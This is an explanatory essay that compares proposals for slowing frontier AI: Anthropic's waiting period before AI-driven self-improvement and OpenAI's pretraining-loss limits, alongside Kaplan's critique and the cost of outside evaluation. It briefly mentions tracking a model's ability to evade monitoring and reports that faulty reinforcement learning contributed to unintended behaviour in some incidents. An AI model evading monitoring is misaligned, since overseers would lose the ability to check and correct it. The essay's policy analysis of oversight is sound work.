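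METR's 11-week assessment suggests that 60 to 90 days is about long enough for one outside investigation. That is too short to discover harms that take six months to appear, or to write new rules in response. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the wait might grow longer.

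The company also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a short delay can be useful. But the delay hurt the company's competitive position. In remarks quoted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, they are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A national law would solve the problem of competition among American companies but not with China, which is why Amodei also wants coordination with China and tighter export controls.

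A waiting period would be hard to define. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. For example, would a company break the rule if an engineer used a new model to fix a bug in a training program? Evaluators inside the company could investigate such cases, but someone would have to write the definition first.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to benefit itself. The charge has some merit. If every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race. But the law would apply only to companies near the frontier, so it would spare small competitors, and Anthropic would have to wait too. Sacks's objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write and enforce the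 rule, but it doesn't show that waiting would fail to make AI safer.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that depend on what a model can do. He would measure this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

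*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes a proposal for companies to agree not to go below a certain loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. On OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of code, and the later model among 2.1.

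This resembles the way airlines moved to lower decision heights. A company would have to wait until it had the evidence, whereas Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed date. A limit based on loss also has an advantage over one based on computing power, because better methods let a company build a stronger model with the same computers. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心.

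But loss is a much looser measure of danger than a decision height, which determines how many seconds the pilot has left. In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but objected that pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

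Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Although Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 are a convincing argument against using loss alone.

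He would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers but harder to measure. METR's range for the speedup, 1.1 to 2.9, shows how uncertain it still is.

A shared limit would also require companies to measure loss the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate it on their own private code, so 0.8 at one company isn't comparable with 0.8 at the other. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had really hurt it competitively. According to The Rupture Brief, their essay names no outside body to check that companies keep to the limits. Kaplan's reply does include evaluators inside the companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half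 full-time staff for 11 weeks, so checking several companies every time they finish a model would take many more evaluators.
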